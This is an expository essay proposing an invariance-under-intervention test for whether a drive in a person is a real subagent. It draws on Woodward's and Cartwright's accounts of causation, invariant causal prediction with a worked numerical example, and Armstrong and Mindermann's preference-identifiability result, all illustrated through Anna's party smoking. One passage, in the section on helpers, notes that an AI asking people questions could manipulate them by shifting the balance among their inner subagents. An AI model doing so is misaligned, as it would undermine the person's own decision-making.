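# Invariance under intervention as a test for whether an inner agent is real

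## What it would mean for a person to contain another agent

Most people who say "part of me wants to quit smoking, and part of me wants a cigarette" mean only that they feel torn. But some psychotherapists and theorists of mind take such statements almost literally and hold that one person can contain several agents with different goals. Under the proposed invariance test, a drive is a real subagent if its goal stays the same when someone changes the person's circumstances, the framing of the choice or the incentives attached to it.

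A *drive* is anything in a person that pushes their behaviour towards some outcome, and it may or may not be an agent. A *subagent* is a part of a person that is itself an agent, with its own goal and some ability to choose how to pursue it. Thirst is a drive, but whether it is also a subagent depends on how it works. A *decomposition* is a way of dividing one person's behaviour among several posited subagents, and there are usually many possible decompositions of the same person.

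### Anna on the balcony

Suppose Anna goes to many parties and, at most of them, steps out onto the balcony to smoke. One friend might attribute this to a nicotine-seeker, an inner agent that wants nicotine and has learned where Anna can get some without annoying the host. Another friend, who knows that crowds tire her, might posit a quiet-seeker that uses smoking as a pretext, since nobody questions a smoker who steps outside. A third might posit a company-seeker, because two or three other smokers are nearly always out there and Anna talks more easily with them than with the people indoors.

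All of these accounts fit the record, because a balcony at a party supplies nicotine, quiet and a small group of people. They differ only in what they predict for evenings Anna has not had, such as one when she has left her cigarettes at home, when the balcony is packed and loud, or when nobody else smokes. The record also fits other accounts. Two of the seekers might take turns, Anna might be a single agent who likes all three things, or she might have a habit of getting up when the music gets louder, whatever is outside. As long as the parties stay the same, her friends could watch for another ten years without learning which account is right.

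### Why behaviour alone does not pick a decomposition

More varied parties would help, though less than one might expect. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a result about the simpler case of a single agent. It models a person as a pair of a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The pair fits the person when p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can produce π no matter which reward function it receives. Anna's policy is therefore compatible with her wanting anything, if the way she pursues it is odd enough.

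The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails as well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find absurd pairs among the simplest. In one, Anna wants nothing and merely follows a fixed rule. In another she is perfectly rational and wants, at every moment, exactly what she then does. A mirror image of this has her averse to everything she does and perfectly incompetent at avoiding it. Even the sensible account of her has a twin of about the same complexity with the opposite reward function. (The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and what makes a language reasonable is itself an open problem.)

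These results bear on the invariance test because they already grant the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Changing Anna's circumstances reveals more of her behaviour, but no amount of behaviour rules out the absurd pairs. The Anna who wants whatever she does would trivially pass any test of constancy. A usable test therefore needs a short list of candidate goals, stated in advance as outcomes such as nicotine or quiet, and some assumption about how competently an agent would pursue each one. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation cannot supply them.

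Dividing Anna among several agents is even less constrained. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. They combine subagents by raising each distribution to a power that serves as its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling the product so that the probabilities sum to one. They prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split in this way into any number of subagents, two or more, all different from one another and from the whole.

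The case of two subagents with equal weight shows why. If Anna's distribution is P and f is any positive function that varies across outcomes, one subagent can have a distribution proportional to P × f and the other to P ÷ f. When the two are multiplied, f cancels, and the square root of the product is proportional to P. One subagent might like the balcony more than Anna does and the other less, by an amount that exactly compensates, so together they behave as she does. Since f is arbitrary, so is the choice of pair. Knowing some of the subagents already doesn't help much, because a further theorem shows that any number of them can be fixed in advance and the set still completed, provided at least two more can be added.

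Lee and colleagues also examine a stricter kind of composition, in which every subagent does better by its own standard under the combined distribution than under its own. No such composition exists when there are only two possible outcomes, but one sometimes exists when there are three or more. This requirement rules out many divisions but doesn't single one out, because where every subagent gains, they all still gain after a small compensating tilt of the kind just described. Their theorems concern a mathematical representation that they developed with neural networks in mind, though they count humans among the agents it describes. The theorems show that the representation permits endless divisions, but not which of these, if any, matches something in a brain.

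*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats this plurality as normal. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The paper describes an imaginary theorist who studies a robot of unknown purpose. The theorist looks for every consistent way of interpreting the robot as an agent and does not expect to find only one.

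### Who posits inner agents, and who objects

Some people posit subagents to explain why people act against their own judgement, an idea the writer Kaj Sotala has developed at most length. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, calls the ordinary picture of a person as one agent a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the details it hides begin to affect the results. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, from that sequence, describes weakness of will as disagreement among subagents that make competing bids for control of the body. In its example, a person checks a phone when bored and wishes to stop. Sotala calls the neural pattern behind the old habit a subagent, but concedes that this is a drastic simplification. The simplification matters because a pattern that boredom triggers regardless of what follows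 may have no goal to maintain. Elsewhere Sotala allows that subagents may be more passive, such as sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn.

Coherence theorems state that a system either behaves as if it maximised a single utility function or wastes resources. *Why Subagents?* looks at how these theorems handle incomplete preferences, where a system does not rank one state of the world against another, and finds another, more abstract reason to model some systems as several agents.

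Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy founded by Richard Schwartz, posits inner agents, which it calls parts, in order to treat people. In *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, an interview with Kseib (2021), Schwartz said that having parts is the mind's natural state and that trauma does not create them, though it can force them into harmful roles. Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* describes the main kinds. Exiles carry painful memories. Managers arrange a person's life so that those memories never surface, and firefighters rush to numb or distract the person when they do. The school also posits a Self, separate from the parts, which is calm and curious and can negotiate with them. A therapist of this school might have Anna speak to whatever sends her to the balcony, and she might hear from a manager that gets her out of the room before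 anyone can find her dull.

According to *What Is Going On In IFS?*, clients should discover their parts, not make them up. Clients may find it hard to tell which they are doing, because asking a part a question may create the part that answers. Sotala, who reports great personal benefit from IFS, noted in 2019 that it had conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence, and better evidence that it works would still not explain why.

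Sceptics accept most of the observations but reject the idea that they involve inner agents. Some people who once thought of themselves as made of subagents now see themselves as a single process with many inconsistent preferences. They compare a subagent to a theatrical mask, which lets the performer express a few preferences that the others usually drown out. A person can learn a lot from talking through the mask, even though there is no separate agent behind it. A related objection is that dividing a person into smaller persons explains nothing, because ordinary learning already accounts for the behaviour. Whatever relieves a painful feeling gets reinforced, without any need for a manager or firefighter. Critics also cite an anecdote from coaching practice, that a harsh inner voice can lose its force when the client imagines the same words in a squeaky tone. This would be strange if the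 voice came from an agent bent on criticising. The anecdote is a simple invariance argument, but it is weak evidence.

Defenders can answer that an agent need not be a small person. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature to a chess engine that pursues checkmate many moves ahead. But if a thermostat is enough of an agent, calling something a "subagent" adds very little to calling it a "drive".

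The stronger objection is that the parts of a mind may be separate without behaving like agents. When someone must decide whether to kill one person to save five, two concerns conflict, but neither bargains with the other or plans around it. When people hide sweets from themselves, or Anna leaves her cigarettes at home because she expects to want one on the balcony, one part does seem to anticipate another. But a single planner who can predict her own later moods would do the same, so these cases are weaker evidence for separate agents than they seem.

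### Three things "real" could mean

People disagree about whether subagents are real partly because "real" has several senses. In the weakest sense, a subagent is real if it is a useful description. Anna's quiet-seeker is real in this sense if talking about it helps her friends predict her or helps her change. Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”*, comes close to this view. Sotala discusses a client with a "confuser" part that muddles her whenever she thinks of something unpleasant, and doubts that any sentient agent is trying to confuse anybody. Sotala thinks it more likely that her brain once learned that confusion relieved discomfort and now repeats the response, but adds that the therapy still works better when people treat such parts as real. Several incompatible ways of dividing one person into subagents can all be useful descriptions.

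A subagent can also be real in the sense of being a cause that works separately. In that case, one could change something in Anna without changing the rest of her, and this would alter when and how she leaves the room. The invariance test is meant to detect subagents that are real in this sense. It is based on a theory of causation in which stability under outside interference is the mark of a real cause.

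Finally, a subagent might have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it. This is a much larger claim, because even if a nicotine-seeker in Anna were separate, stubborn and inventive, it would still be unclear whether anyone but Anna is worse off when it gets no nicotine.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a difficulty for the causal sense. It lists conditions for agency, including a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and holds that whether a system meets them depends on an observer's prior commitments. The boundary is the hardest condition to meet inside a person. Anna's skin separates her from her surroundings, but her nicotine-seeker has only the boundary that somebody chooses when dividing her into parts, and a test can't start until that choice is made.

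### Applying the test, and where it comes from

A change of circumstances might be a party with an empty garden and no balcony, or a nicotine patch that Anna puts on before she leaves home. A change of framing describes the same options differently, as when a friend proposes "some air" instead of the usual "a cigarette". For a change of incentives, the host could make smokers do the washing-up. The goal has to stay the same through these changes, and often the behaviour must change to keep serving it. If the balcony were locked, a nicotine-seeker would take Anna down to the street or have her chew nicotine gum. If she goes out with the patch on, lights nothing, and stands at the far end away from the others, that is evidence for the quiet-seeker over its rivals.

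No explicit earlier statement of this test for a person's subagents has been found. The test is reconstructed from other theories, mainly about causation, statistical relationships that hold across different environments, and how to detect agents in general. *Discovering Agents* (2022) contains the closest formal test. It counts a system as trying to influence something only if the system would adapt its behaviour in counterfactual situations, but it is about agents in general, not the parts of a person.

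An earlier post closer to the human case, moridinamael's *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* (2021), assumes that inner agents exist and asks which of them a powerful AI should heed. It notes that some disappear once a person sees through the belief that sustained them. But moridinamael would not discard everything that true information would dissolve, fearing that a person's sense of meaning might go with it. A drive could still have value even if its fragility under new information shows that it is not a subagent.

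### Why the choice matters to a helper

Anyone who tries to do what Anna wants has to assume some account of her, even if only tacitly. A host who thinks she wants nicotine keeps gum in the kitchen, one who thinks she wants quiet shows her the spare room, and one who thinks she wants company seats her beside two good talkers. If the host has the wrong account, the gesture is wasted or mildly irritating. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to quantify the general problem. If a helper can't rule out any reward function, every course of action risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

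Asking Anna what she wants may not settle the matter, because the question can influence her answer. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, an essay about AI systems that learn what people value, points out that carefully chosen queries can give a voice to different subagents or shift the balance of power among them. At eleven at night, Anna may sincerely answer yes to both "Do you need a cigarette?" and "Shall we go home?" A machine that asks such questions and acts on the answers has considerable room to manipulate her. The essay therefore distinguishes doing what a person says when asked from serving the whole system, including the process by which its parts settle their disagreements. To serve the whole system, a helper needs to know what its parts are.

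## Why invariance is taken as a sign of real causes

Anna's friends disagree about her because they have only seen that parties, balconies, cigarettes and quiet go together. Scientists have the same difficulty with correlations. One influential answer is that a causal relationship still holds when someone interferes with the things it relates, whereas a mere correlation usually doesn't. The philosopher James Woodward has developed this answer most fully, and the invariance test borrows from it.

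*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) uses the example of a barometer. Its reading drops before a storm because a fall in atmospheric pressure causes both the drop and the storm. Turning the dial by hand neither causes nor prevents a storm, so the reading is not a cause of storms, even if it predicts them well.

### What counts as an intervention

Changing X to see whether Y changes is good evidence about whether X causes Y only if nothing else that matters changes too, so Woodward defines an intervention strictly. The intervention must be wholly responsible for the change in X. It must affect Y only through X, if at all, and must leave the relationships between Y and its other causes as they were. It must also be uncorrelated with any other cause of Y.

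The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes such a change as "surgical" and gives examples of manipulations that fall short. An experimenter might check the atmospheric pressure before deciding where to set the dial. The reading would then still correlate with storms, because the experimenter's choice depends on the pressure. Or patients might recover after taking a useless drug because receiving any treatment helps them. The treatment then affects recovery, but not through the drug. A nicotine patch on Anna's arm falls short for the same reason if it also reminds her that she means to quit.

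A natural process with the right causal history counts as an intervention, even without human involvement. The definition of an intervention uses causal terms, so it cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept. Woodward accepts this circularity but argues that it is harmless in practice. An experimenter can test whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer, but needs a good deal of other causal knowledge about the intervention I and the other causes of Y.

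### What stays the same

A generalisation is invariant, in Woodward's sense, if it continues to hold under interventions on the things it describes. Woodward contrasts this with an accidental truth, that all the coins in his pocket are dimes. This stays true when the weather changes, but that stability counts for very little because the weather is irrelevant to which coins are in his pocket. The relevant intervention is to put a different kind of coin in the pocket, which makes the generalisation false because the new coin does not turn into a dime.

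A causal relationship does better. Let a plant's height be

height = a × fertiliser + b × water + other influences.

If this equation is causal, adding a unit of fertiliser changes the height by a, and adding a unit of water changes it by b. Invariance means that the numbers a and b and the form of the equation stay the same while the amounts and the height change. If the plant grew to the same height however much fertiliser it got, that would be evidence that fertiliser does nothing. Similarly, a constant goal would be a stable relationship between Anna's options and her actions, and the actions themselves could vary a great deal.

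Invariance can also separate models that fit the same data equally well, which is what makes it attractive for choosing among decompositions. Woodward borrows an example from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan, with two systems of equations for the same four variables. In one system X₃ and X₄ influence each other. In the other, both depend only on X₁ and X₂. The two systems imply exactly the same statistics, so no amount of passive observation could favour either. But they disagree about what happens if someone sets X₃ from outside: X₄ changes according to one system and stays put according to the other. The economist Trygve Haavelmo had used the word "autonomy" for this kind of stability in 1944. (Woodward adds that in the correct model it should be possible to alter each coefficient separately.)

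This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because their observer knows only the person's behaviour and never intervenes on anything inside the person. Duncan's systems can be told apart only because someone can set X₃ directly.

### Why invariance comes in degrees

The plant equation holds for modest amounts of fertiliser and water. It fails if someone applies a hundred times as much, or heats the plant to 1000°C. Woodward concludes that invariance is always relative to a range of changes, even in physics, where Coulomb's law of electric force breaks down at very small distances. A relationship that holds over a wider range gives a deeper explanation. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), Woodward allows an invariant generalisation to have exceptions, or to hold only in a limited region and period, because the idea would otherwise be hard to use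 in psychology.

Causation, by contrast, is a yes-or-no matter. X causes Y if at least some interventions on X change Y. Woodward illustrates the difference in a Brains Blog post, *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. If someone shoots you through the heart at close range, you die, and you would have died in other weather, in better health or with a higher income. If someone drops a piece of paper from a tall building, it lands at a particular spot in the street, but a slightly different wind would have carried it elsewhere. Both are cases of causation, but the connection between the shot and the death would hold under many more changes in circumstances.

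Woodward thinks people have good reason to prefer more invariant relationships, because these are more "exportable" to new situations and give more control. But a test that demands invariance is stricter than a test for causes. If a wish for quiet makes Anna go outside only on evenings when the room is warm and nobody is talking to her, the wish is still a cause of her going out on those evenings.

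There is also no natural point at which a relationship becomes invariant enough. Woodward gives no general measure of the size of the range of changes under which a relationship holds. He compares two relationships when the range of one lies entirely inside the range of the other, as it does for Duncan's systems if the system with mutual influence is correct. When two ranges only partly overlap, this comparison gives no ranking, and someone has to decide which changes matter more.

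### Cartwright's theorem and its conditions

Woodward argues for the connection between invariance and causation largely from examples. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Cartwright proved it for *linear deterministic systems*, in which every effect is a weighted sum of its causes and chance plays no part. Cartwright also assumes that causation never runs in a loop, that an effect has only one set of weights for a given set of causes, and that a cause in an equation can be replaced by its own causes. Finally, Cartwright assumes that any relation between two quantities follows from causal laws, which rules out brute coincidence.

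The theorem is that a true equation in such a system is causally correct exactly when it is invariant in all its independent variables, singly and in any combination. "Causally correct" means that the equation records one of nature's causal laws, with the right weights. Intervening on a quantity here means moving to a system in which that quantity has a fixed value and the laws that normally determine it are gone. The other laws remain, except for those that describe causes acting through that quantity.

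The barometer shows how this works. Let P be the fall in pressure, B the drop in the reading, u an error from a sticky needle, and S the strength of the storm. Suppose the causal laws are

B = P + u and S = 2P.

It follows that S = 2B − 2u, which is as true as the laws but makes the barometer look like a cause of storms. If someone fixes the barometer at some reading, the law for B no longer applies. S still equals 2P, but S = 2B − 2u is generally false. If someone fixes the pressure instead, S = 2P holds at every value.

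A causally correct equation must be invariant, because fixing a cause removes the laws that produced it but leaves the law by which it acts. To prove the converse, Cartwright observes that a true equation that is not itself a causal law must come from combining several laws, as S = 2B − 2u did. She then shows by induction that no such combination can remain true when each of its independent variables is fixed in turn.

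The result depends heavily on what "intervention" means. Many writers use the word for a milder operation that changes the values of the quantities but leaves every law in place. Under that operation, S = 2B − 2u always holds. If the needle sticks more, B and u rise together, and if the pressure falls further, B and S rise together. Every true equation is invariant in this way, including those that present one effect of a common cause as the cause of another, so invariance is not a mark of causes under this definition.

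Cartwright distinguishes two senses each of "intervention", "invariance" and "causal claim", which gives eight versions of the thesis, and settles three of them. Invariance is a test of causal correctness when the laws vary, but not when only the values vary. Varying the values can still test whether an equation correctly predicts how much the effect changes when each listed cause shifts. For that test, the experimenter must hold fixed every other influence on the system, including those nobody has thought of.

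Cartwright also admits that she does not know how to tell, in a real experiment, whether someone has replaced a law or only changed a value. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the theorem to people. Anna's patch, for example, might replace the mechanism that normally sets her craving, or it might only feed a different value into that mechanism.

### From invariance back to causes

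Haavelmo knew that causes produce invariant relationships. According to Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), nobody considered the reverse inference, from invariance to causes, until much more recently. The invariance test depends on this reverse inference, because anyone using the test starts from an observed constancy and concludes that something real produced it.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it into a statistical method, *invariant causal prediction*. The method needs a target Y, a list of candidate predictors, and data from several *environments*, which are simply different conditions, such as an untouched system and one that somebody has disturbed. Nobody has to know what the disturbance was or which predictors it affected. The central assumption is that some set of predictors S\* satisfies, in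 every environment,

Y = constant + weighted sum of the predictors in S\* + noise,

with the same weights, the same distribution of noise, and noise that is independent of the predictors in S\*. The predictors themselves may behave quite differently from one environment to the next. In the standard linear models, the direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as there are no hidden common causes and no environment interferes with Y itself.

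The procedure has three steps:

1. Take every subset of the predictors, including the empty one, and test whether its relationship to Y is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the predictors that belong to all of the kept subsets.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the result has at most a 5% chance of including anything outside S\*. This is because the result is the intersection of the sets that pass, so it can include something outside S\* only if S\* fails its test.

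### A worked example

Suppose Y = 2X₁ + noise, where X₁ and the noise each have variance 1, so Y has variance 4 + 1 = 5. X₂ is an effect of Y, with X₂ = Y + further noise. All the quantities are normally distributed with mean zero. The further noise has variance 1 in environment 1 and variance 5 in environment 2. Environment 3 is like environment 1 except that X₁ has variance 4.

The slope of Y on X₂ is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of X₂. In environment 1 this is 5/6, or 0.83, and in environment 2 it is 5/10, or 0.50.

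| Predictors | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y: 5 | variance of Y: 5 | variance of Y: 17 |
| X₁ | slope 2 | slope 2 | slope 2 |
| X₂ | slope 0.83 | slope 0.50 | slope 0.94 |
| X₁ and X₂ | slopes 1 and 0.50 | slopes 1.67 and 0.17 | slopes 1 and 0.50 |

With only environments 1 and 2, the method correctly discards X₂, which appears in no subset that passes. But it doesn't return X₁ either. Nothing has disturbed X₁, so Y has the same distribution in both environments, and the empty set passes along with {X₁}. These two sets have no member in common, so the result is empty. Adding environment 3 makes the empty set fail, so only {X₁} passes and the method returns X₁, the true cause.

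Comparing only environments 1 and 3 shows why the method takes an intersection. Nobody disturbed X₂ separately between these two, so the set {X₁, X₂} passes even though X₂ is an effect. The set {X₁} also passes, and the intersection of the two sets excludes X₂.

### When the environments barely differ

If the environments are copies of one another, the slope on X₂ is 0.83 in all of them, as steady as the slope on X₁. All four subsets pass, nothing belongs to every one of them, and the method returns nothing. (Every subset passes here because the data are normally distributed. With other distributions some may fail, but the empty set still passes and the result is still empty.)

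So a relationship that stays constant across near-identical situations is not evidence of a cause. Ten more years of identical parties would add data about Anna but no new environments. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) also notes that the intersection is empty when the environments differ too little.

More data can help when the environments differ. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) bounds the chance of wrongly accepting a subset of predictors that lacks a true cause. This chance falls exponentially as the sample grows, provided the environments still differ after accounting for the predictors in the subset. The proof requires strong assumptions, including exactly two types of environment in equal numbers, and the bound becomes useless as the number of environments grows without limit.

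### Interfering with the target

The method requires that no environment act on Y directly. Suppose that in another environment the variance of the noise in Y rises from 1 to 3. The slope on X₁ is still 2, but the noise has changed, so {X₁} fails the invariance test, as do the other three subsets. The method then returns no causes, which avoids a false claim but misses the true cause. If such interference is rare, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset that is invariant in all but a few environments. With people, it is hard to rule out direct effects on Y, because a bribe or a threat may act directly on the behaviour under study.

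Hidden common causes of the predictors and the target Y also violate the basic assumption. Bühlmann reports that the method's errors still tend to be tolerable in this case. If no causal influences cancel out exactly, then with high probability every variable it returns is at least an indirect cause of Y.

### How many causes the method misses

Because of its strict guarantee against false findings, invariant causal prediction can miss real causes. In simulations by Peters and colleagues, it kept its rate of false findings at or below 5%, while every rival method exceeded 40% in some settings. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of 100 scenarios, compared with 54 for one of those rivals. Bühlmann describes an application to 6,170 yeast genes, using 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. The method found only eight significant effects, six of which deletion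 experiments confirmed.

Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, measured more directly how many true causes the method misses. They simulated ten predictors, eight of them true causes, and disturbed each predictor in its own environment. With weak disturbances and a 5% error level, the original method found 1.37 causes on average. Li and Goeman propose two less strict guarantees. One limits the expected share of false causes among the findings. The other gives a minimum number of true causes in any group of predictors, without identifying them. In the same simulation, this minimum averaged 3.24 for the full group of ten.

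Li and Goeman also reanalysed data on 4,739 American high-school students, looking for the causes of completing a bachelor's degree. At a 10% error level, the original method selected the student's test score and whether the father had graduated from college. Limiting the share of false findings instead produced a larger set that also included an indicator for students who were neither African American nor Hispanic. Li and Goeman doubt that this is a direct cause and think it more likely stands in for family background, school quality or access to resources. The minimum-number guarantee showed that at least five variables in a particular set of eight were true causes, but it did not identify which ones.

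None of these refinements reduces the number of tests, which doubles with each added predictor because every subset must be tested. Ten predictors require 1,024 tests, and the thirteen in the schooling data require 8,192. Researchers with many predictors therefore usually screen them first, but the guarantee no longer holds if the screening removes a true cause.

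## The test written out for a single drive

Like invariant causal prediction, the invariance test needs something to explain (Anna's behaviour at parties), a list of candidate explanations (the goals she might have) and several environments (evenings that differ in known ways).

### The procedure

1. Name the candidate goals in advance. Each goal *g* is an outcome, such as nicotine or quiet, that an agent could reach in more than one way. Add an assumption *m* about which means the agent knows of and how well it chooses among them.
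2. Choose the intervention set *C*, which contains an ordinary condition and others that change the circumstances, the framing or the incentives.
3. For each goal *g* and each condition *c*, work out B(*g*, *m*, *c*), the behaviour that an agent with that goal would show in that condition.
4. Record the actual behaviour in every condition and compare it with the predictions from each candidate goal.

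A goal survives if its predictions match the behaviour in every condition, within a margin of error that the observer fixed beforehand, and the drive passes if its goal survives. Both *g* and *m* must stay the same throughout. If Anna's friends could adjust *m* after each evening, every goal would survive, because a strange enough planner can fit any behaviour to any goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

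### Anna's evenings

At an ordinary party, Anna smokes six cigarettes on the balcony. Her friends list nicotine, company and quiet as candidate goals. They also list a rival explanation without a goal, which is that she goes to the balcony out of habit whenever the music gets louder. They assume that Anna notices any changes in the flat and prefers to have an excuse for leaving the crowd. They allow an error of one trip per evening.

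Then they change one thing at a time. On one evening, Anna chews enough nicotine gum to replace her usual cigarettes. On a second, the other smokers stay at home. On a third, the host invites all the guests to use a quiet back bedroom, which gives Anna her excuse.

| | Ordinary evening | After nicotine gum | Other smokers absent | Quiet room open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine-seeker | 6 cigarettes | 0 | 6 | 6, no visits to the room |
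| Company-seeker | 6 cigarettes | 6 | 0 | 6, no visits to the room |
| Quiet-seeker | 6 cigarettes | 6 | 6 | 0, plus 6 visits to the room |
| Balcony habit | 6 cigarettes | 6 | 6 | 6, no visits to the room |
| What Anna does | 6 cigarettes | 6 | 6 | 1, plus 5 visits to the room |

The gum evening eliminates the nicotine-seeker, and the evening without other smokers eliminates the company-seeker. The evening when the host opens the bedroom eliminates the habit, which should have taken Anna to the balcony as usual. The quiet-seeker survives all four evenings. Anna withdraws from the crowd six times on each of them, though on the last she mostly goes to the bedroom instead of the balcony. The one cigarette she still smokes that evening is within the margin of error, and perhaps somebody else was in the bedroom at the time.

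The numbers would be the same if Anna were undivided and liked quiet. The test selects a goal, but when her friends drew up their list, they assumed that the goal belongs to a part of her.

To change the framing, the host shuts the bedroom and replaces the "Smokers" sign on the balcony door with one that reads "Fresh air". Anna goes out six times but lights only two cigarettes. The sign should not affect how much she smokes if she wants nicotine, but if she wants quiet, it gives her an excuse to go out without a cigarette.

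To change the incentive, the host puts the old sign back and makes smokers wash ten glasses for every cigarette. Anna doesn't smoke at all but still goes out six times. If she were seeking nicotine, she would have washed the glasses, smoked in the street or asked for gum.

The result would be harder to interpret if the host penalized quiet itself by making anyone who left the living room wash up. If Anna's withdrawals fell from six to three, she might still want quiet as much as before, but not always enough to wash up for it. To predict the fall, her friends would have to say in advance how many glasses she would wash for a few minutes of quiet. If they chose the number afterwards, they could fit almost any fall. Incentives are therefore most informative when they penalize one means to a goal and leave another unpenalized.

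### A constant goal is not yet an invariant relationship

The test's justification comes from the theory of causation, but it has three gaps. One is that invariance, in Woodward's sense, belongs to relationships. In the plant equation, the coefficients stay the same while the fertiliser, the water and the height vary. "Anna wants quiet" contains nothing that varies, so it could stay true through any number of changes without showing how one thing depends on another.

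Her friends can repair this by turning the goal into a rule that connects options with actions. For each option *a*, let *q*(*a*) be the amount of quiet it would bring. The rule is that Anna takes the acceptable option with the highest *q*(*a*). When the host opens the bedroom, the values of *q* change and so does Anna's action, but the rule still holds. Someone can test the rule by intervening on the things it relates.

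The repair makes the test differ from ordinary causal inference. Many methods in causal machine learning assume that each mechanism stays fixed when others change. For example, countries differ in altitude, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. *Discovering Agents* points out that an agent's decision rule violates this assumption, because the agent revises the rule when the effects of its actions change. Anna's decision rule changed from "go to the balcony" to "go to the back bedroom". The way she arrives at such rules stayed fixed, but it is one level further from anything her friends can observe.

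### Weak changes let every candidate pass

If Anna's friends had changed only the music, the snacks and the colour of the curtains, she would have smoked six cigarettes every time, as all three candidate goals predict. Invariant causal prediction returns only the predictors common to all the surviving sets, so when environments barely differ, it returns none. The invariance test lacks this safeguard, so an experimenter who changed less would find more subagents. Nicotine, company and quiet would each have persisted through every change, and each would therefore count as the goal of a real subagent.

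The obvious remedy is to borrow the safeguard as well, and claim only what all the surviving candidates agree on. The test would then give no verdict when the parties are nearly identical. A useful intervention has to separate things that normally go together. The philosopher Larry Wright gave an example in 1973. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Daylight normally changes along with other things that matter to them, but an experimenter with lamps can change the light alone. Wright concluded that the goal of the movement is a constant level of light, although he thought its biological function was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators.

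Even with strong interventions, the safeguard can rule out only rivals that somebody has thought of. Anna's balcony and the back bedroom are both cooler than the living room, so a coolness-seeker would also have passed the test on all four evenings. Her friends could rule it out by turning up the bedroom radiator, but other candidates would remain.

### The change may reach the goal itself

An intervention on Anna's circumstances should affect her behaviour only through those circumstances. Suppose the host gives her two large glasses of wine and her withdrawals fall from six to one. The wine might have made the crowd less tiring, so that a quiet-seeker with the same goal needed to withdraw less often. It might have removed her wish for quiet for the evening. Or she might never have had that wish, and something else that the wine affects made her go outside.

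To choose among these explanations, her friends would need to know what in Anna carries the goal and whether wine affects it. But if they knew that, they would hardly need the test. Unlike the harmless circularity in Woodward's definition of an intervention, this circularity is a problem, because the invariance test requires knowledge of the thing it is supposed to find. Invariant causal prediction similarly requires that no environment act directly on the target, but researchers can at least measure that target.

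Evidence from other settings can help a little. If Anna walks past three half-empty carriages on the train home to sit in the silent one, the wine probably hasn't removed her wish for quiet. This inference assumes that the same goal governs her behaviour on trains and at parties, which is already a claim about how to divide her into parts.

### Goals written after the fact

After the gum evening, someone who believes in the nicotine-seeker could say that Anna wants *inhaled* nicotine. This revision is legitimate because it makes a new prediction, that she will go on smoking when the bedroom is open. When that prediction fails, the believer can say that she wants inhaled nicotine except when a bedroom is available. If the revisions continue, the goal becomes a list: six cigarettes on an ordinary evening, six after gum, six without the other smokers, and one cigarette plus five visits when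 the bedroom is open. Anna's goal is then to do whatever she did in each condition, so it never changes and she always achieves it.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* proves a general version of this. For any system that behaves deterministically, there is an imaginary task for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. In one such task, the system can never succeed once it departs from what it actually does. The paper describes the result as a kind of no-go theorem, because behaving optimally for some goal cannot distinguish agents from other systems. According to the paper, goals of this kind probably won't often help to explain a real agent, and a better choice among goals may depend on limits to a system's memory and other resources.

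Two restrictions keep such goals out of the invariance test. A candidate goal must not mention the experimental conditions, and it must predict what will happen in an untried condition. Suppose the bedroom is open but four guests are in it, playing cards and shouting. A quiet-seeker should go back to the balcony, but the list gives no prediction because it doesn't include this evening.

### Persistence and plasticity

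Even with these restrictions, a fixed response can look like a fixed goal. A person who leaves every party at eleven does the same thing whatever happens, but may not be aiming at anything. Two older ideas from the philosophy of biology, mainly from Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, help tell the two apart. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course towards a goal after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points or by different means.

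*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) gives the example of a homing torpedo. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it shows persistence by turning back towards its target once they have gone. It shows plasticity because it can find the ship whether the crew launch it from the south or the west. Anna shows persistence if a guest stops her in the corridor for ten minutes and she then continues to the balcony. She shows plasticity when she uses the bedroom instead.

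Lee and McShea also propose a way to measure each property. If an entity makes N moves, of which G bring it closer to the goal, its persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where R is the share of moves that would bring it closer by chance. On an open line R is 0.5, so an entity that moves towards its goal 70 times out of 100 has a persistence of (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. The correction for chance matters at parties too. If two of the three doors out of the living room lead somewhere quiet, someone who picks doors at random will find quiet two times in three, and P gives no credit for that.

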